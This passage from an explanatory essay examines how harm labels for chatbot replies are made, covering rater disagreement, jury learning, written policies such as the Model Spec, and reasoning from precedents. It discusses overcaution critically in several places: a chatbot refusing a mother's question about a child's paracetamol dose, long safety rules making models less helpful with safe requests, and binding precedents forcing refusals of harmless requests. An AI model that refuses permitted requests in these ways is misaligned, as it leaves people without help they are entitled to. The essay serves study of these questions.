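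Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, studied AI-generated pictures, not chatbot replies. They had 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity judge 1,000 prompt-picture pairs. Overall reliability was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers had favoured pictures that split an earlier panel. Even so, a rater's group did little to predict the rating. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. This fell to 53% when raters estimated how harmful other people would find the picture. *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of generated pictures, also found that people agreed more about harm to others than about harm to themselves.

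The most detailed recent evidence on individual differences comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans rated 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (maximally harmful). Everyone saw the same two examples, a question about the weather at 0 and one about trafficking children at 100. People agreed about requests near the ends of the scale but much less about those in between, such as a question about which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm. The two examples showed what the ends of the scale meant but not how to weigh a borderline request.

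Personal traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained about 2% of the variation in these ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27%. A company that recruits a balanced pool of raters therefore has not accounted for most of the differences between one person's ratings and another's.

### The same opinions with a different majority

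Even when groups do differ sharply, the total depends on how many people from each are in the pool. Suppose that 20% of group A and 80% of group B call a certain reply harmful, and a company hires 100 raters:

| Raters hired | "Harmful" votes from A | "Harmful" votes from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 from A, 30 from B | 14 | 24 | 38% |
| 40 from A, 60 from B | 8 | 48 | 56% |

The majority verdict changes from "not harmful" to "harmful", although nobody has changed their mind. The company can't solve this by hiring more raters in the same proportions, because a thousand of them would give the same two percentages.

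Most datasets use only three to five raters for each item, so the label depends partly on who happens to be chosen. If a company draws five people at random from a large pool, the probability that most of them call the reply harmful is 28% if the pool has the first mix and 61% if it has the second. The dataset's users will usually see only the label "harmful" or "safe", with no sign of how uncertain it was.

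The right mix of raters depends on the question. If 70% of the chatbot's users belong to group A, then 38% is the better estimate of what its users think. If the reply mocks group B's religion, the company may have good reason to give group B more weight than its share of users. But if the raters disagree about what injuries the reply would cause, the company shouldn't settle the matter by counting votes. If they dispute whether a dose of a drug is dangerous, for example, it should ask a pharmacologist.

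### Information or a badly written task?

Perspectivist researchers want to keep disagreement as information. Federico Cabitza and co-authors distinguish a weak version of this view, which collects several labels for each item but may merge them later, from a strong version, which keeps every label through training and testing. Plank likewise argues that variation between people matters at every stage, from collecting data to evaluating models.

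Yvette Oortwijn and co-authors took nearly the opposite position in 2021, arguing that disagreement between annotators is a sign of a badly designed or badly described task, unless researchers set out to collect different viewpoints. They recommend that annotators work through their differences systematically until they reach consensus. Whether this applies to the label "harmful" depends on whether the label is supposed to record viewpoints or apply a standard, and companies seldom say which.

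In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both sides in the DICES ratings. They looked for simple rules that reproduced each rater's labels, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject", and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. They had earlier checked the method on two simulated raters, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe, and it recovered the difference.

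Some of the human raters called a reply unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded well. Clearer instructions would help them rate the reply instead of the user's message. Others objected in two cases that the instructions didn't cover: when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

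Other disagreements seemed to reflect differences in values. In one conversation, a user argued that the earth is flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature before turning to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues warn that the line between unclear rules and differing values is blurry, because clarifying a rule about changing the subject means deciding how firmly a chatbot should correct people.

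For any particular label, a company could gather evidence by rewriting the instructions and asking the same raters whether the reply breaks the rule and whether the rule is a good one. Oortwijn and co-authors are right about the label if the disagreement disappears and the raters say they had misunderstood the task. The perspectivists are right if the raters now agree that the reply breaks the rule but still disagree about whether the rule is good, give the same answers a month later, and can explain why others disagree. Agreement that the reply breaks the rule wouldn't be enough to show which view is right, because people can correctly apply a rule they think is foolish.

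The company also has to remove careless raters without removing dissenters. Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable raters partly by flagging people who disagreed with others unusually often, then inspected each person's answers before excluding anyone. Without that inspection, they could have removed the views the dataset was meant to preserve. Fleisig and colleagues recommend the safer check of including a few items so clear that no attentive person could get them wrong.

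### Predicting a jury

If disagreement is worth keeping, a model can learn from many people's labels to predict what share of a population would call a reply harmful, such as 0.38, instead of giving one verdict. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) explains why researchers need two scores to test these predictions. If the true share is 20% and the model predicts 80%, it gets the amount of disagreement exactly right, since 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2, but it gets the majority wrong. According to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), earlier work found that language models generally struggle to predict human disagreement.

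Even if a prediction of 38% is correct, someone still has to decide whether that number is a problem. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who evaluate language models. One of them complained that after a measurement gives you a number, you have to decide "when will this number become problematic?"

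Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a method that does produce a verdict:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would label a new item, much as a film website predicts each customer's ratings.
2. Someone specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom half are women and a quarter are Black.
3. The software draws annotators who fit the description and predicts each one's rating.
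4. It repeats the draw many times, averages the ratings of each jury, and takes the median of these averages.

The software also displays how the predicted jurors voted. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the juries implicit in the original dataset, and using them changed 14% of the outcomes. The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that made the same prediction for every rater.

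Li and colleagues' ratings of chatbot requests support modelling individuals. GPT-5's predictions of a person's ratings for new requests were off by about 20 points out of 100 when it was given 100 of that person's own ratings, and by about 26 when it was given only average ratings. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on every rating, including those that disagreed, reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. The full set had about three ratings for every reply, so some of the gain may have come from having more examples.

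A critic can object that the method only moves the dispute from the reply to the jury. Gordon and colleagues' software can find the smallest change in a jury's make-up that would reverse its decision. In the example with 70 raters from group A, giving 21 of their seats to group B would be enough. A manager who wants a particular verdict could use this to choose a jury that reaches it. Gordon and colleagues present their method as progress when a well-intentioned person uses it, and they reply that every dataset already has a jury, usually one that nobody chose deliberately. That is a good reason to choose the jury openly and fix its proportions before anyone knows the outcome.

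The majority of a fairly chosen jury can also be mistaken. Most jurors might think a herbal remedy is safe when it damages the liver, or call a reply harmful because it explains how two men can marry. An expert can correct the mistake about the liver. To guard against the mistake about marriage, a company can require more than a bare majority or not let the jury decide some subjects, but it needs a reason other than the vote count. Predicted jurors also never hear such a reason, because the software adds up what people would have said on their own, without the discussion that can change real jurors' minds before they vote.

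### Judging against a written policy

A company can instead write down its reasons in advance, in a published policy of principles, rules and examples. A person or a model then finds the rules that apply to a conversation and decides whether the reply complies. The company uses these decisions to train its chatbot. Raters no longer report whether they personally object to a reply, so differences in taste should matter less.

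In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with OpenAI's published policy, the Model Spec. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address the board wanted a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing would halve the firm's IT costs. A chatbot can't fully do as the user asks and also warn that the promise may be false.

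Three models from different companies then judged whether replies by five OpenAI models complied with the policy. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. The failure rate therefore depended heavily on the rule for combining the judgments. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed on 9.7% if a majority of judges had to object to each reply, but on 49.4% if one objection was enough. These judges date from 2025, and newer models may read the policy more consistently, though that won't help where two principles conflict.

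*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters whose principles conflict to judges, who have to decide which principle matters more in each case. If someone tells a chatbot about feeling tired, the reply "Go talk to your doctor now" follows the principle of referring people to experts but not the principle of reducing patients' anxiety. A rater who only marks the reply as better or worse leaves no record of how she weighed the two principles.

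A company could check a policy for these problems before using it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines "consequential ambiguity" as disagreement among people with different values about which concrete actions comply with a text. A rule may have more or less of this ambiguity than its wording suggests. "Be kind to users" is ambiguous in this sense if half of readers think kindness requires correcting a flat-earther and half think kindness forbids it. "Never mention a brand" has little of this ambiguity, since even people who consider the rule silly would mostly agree on what complies with it.

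The most troubling problem with relying on a policy is that every judge may agree that a reply broke a rule when the rule itself is wrong. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to discuss doses of medicine, and a mother asks at night how much paracetamol she can safely give her child. A refusal follows the rule, but it may lead her to guess the dose. The company's own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity, can also lead it to call a reply harmful when only the company is likely to be harmed.

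Defenders of written policies can answer that somebody has to be responsible for the chatbot, and that people can criticise a published rule, as they did Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. A doctor who reads the rule about medicines can explain why it is dangerous, and one amendment will fix every later reply. This defence depends on the company being willing to publish its policy and to change it when critics are right.

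### Reasoning from decided cases

When rules conflict or don't cover a case, some courts rely on precedents, which are earlier decisions that later judges have to follow. Chen and Zhang (2023) adapted this practice for people and language models in *Case Law Grounding*. For each new item, their software finds the 15 past cases with the most similar text. The person or model marks each case as a precedent or as different in a way that matters. The decisions in the chosen precedents then determine the new decision.

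Chen and Zhang tested the method on decisions to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and on toxicity ratings from two groups of people with different experiences of online abuse. In four of the five groups, precedents raised accuracy over written guidelines by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people decided and by 20.8 to 32.9 points when a language model did. In the fifth, a forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, the difference was not significant, possibly because its moderators tend to be lenient in doubtful cases.

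The human participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the past cases, without having to follow them. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these verdicts were no more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines, so the gain came from making the precedents binding. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that legal precedent likewise makes judges follow some decisions they disagree with.

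But "accuracy" here means agreement with the group's earlier decisions or ratings. A method that copies those decisions has an advantage on this test, even if the decisions were unjust. The result is still useful to a community that wants its moderators to treat similar comments alike.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tried cases on chatbot replies directly. They gave three open models either a long list of safety rules or a few simple rules with illustrative cases, then scored how much useful detail each model gave in response to harmful requests:

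| Model | No added guidance | Long rules | Short rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Deepthought-8B | 7.02 | 1.20 | 0.24 |

Lower scores are better. The long rules also made all three models less helpful with safe requests, perhaps because the models reacted to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about cutting jobs at a company. When Jin and colleagues trained two of the models on each kind of guidance, cases again did better than long rules on both harmful and safe requests. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger one might handle long rules well. The experiment shows that examples can help a model apply a standard. Jin and colleagues call their cases precedents, but no court or panel had decided them, so the experiment doesn't show that the standard has any authority.

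### What a precedent adds to an example

The face classifier's prototypes, like legal precedents, are past cases that determine new decisions. A precedent can have more authority than a prototype because of who decided it and how. Training selects a prototype because it helps the model reproduce its training labels. A court decides a case because someone brought a complaint, and both sides can argue before a legally appointed judge. The judge publishes her reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal.

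A panel's written reasons matter most for later cases. Suppose a chatbot tells a fifteen-year-old girl how to fast for three days, and a panel rules that the reply was harmful. Later, a healthy man of forty asks about fasting for Ramadan. A model that stores only the earlier reply and the label "harmful" has to rely on how similar the two texts are, and both are about going without food. If the panel wrote that its decision depended on the girl's age and her wish to lose weight, the next panel can see that the man's case is different. The written reason can't settle every future case, but it shows which similarity the panel thought important.

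*Alignment as Jurisprudence* explains that when several rules fit the earlier decisions equally well, judges choose between them by considering matters such as justice and policy. If a panel does this openly, critics can dispute its reasons. An encoder also extends its prototypes to new cases in one way rather than another, but it provides no reasons to dispute.

Chen and Zhang's method keeps only part of this procedure. Participants mark whether a past case applies but don't say why, because written arguments would take too long. Some of the past decisions came from moderators, who have some authority over their own forums, and others came from people rating toxicity for a researcher, who have no authority over anyone. The method improved the match with both sets of decisions, so its success doesn't depend on whether the people who made them had the right to decide.

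Binding precedents can also preserve a mistake. If the panel's first ruling on fasting is too strict, later panels will have to refuse harmless requests, and each refusal will look like further support for the ruling. Courts limit this danger by distinguishing new cases from old ones and sometimes overruling an old decision. A chatbot company would need similar powers and a panel it can't simply instruct. Gordon and colleagues mention Facebook's Oversight Board, which sets precedents for the platform's decisions, as one attempt to move such judgments to a separate body.

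The grounds for overruling a panel would depend on what it had decided. If the panel called a reply about fasting harmful because it expected injuries, and medical studies later find none, it should withdraw the prediction. If a later panel thinks the joke to the widower was acceptable, no study can show which panel was right. The later panel would have to explain what the earlier one had overlooked or weighed badly, and people who have been in the widower's position should be able to reply.
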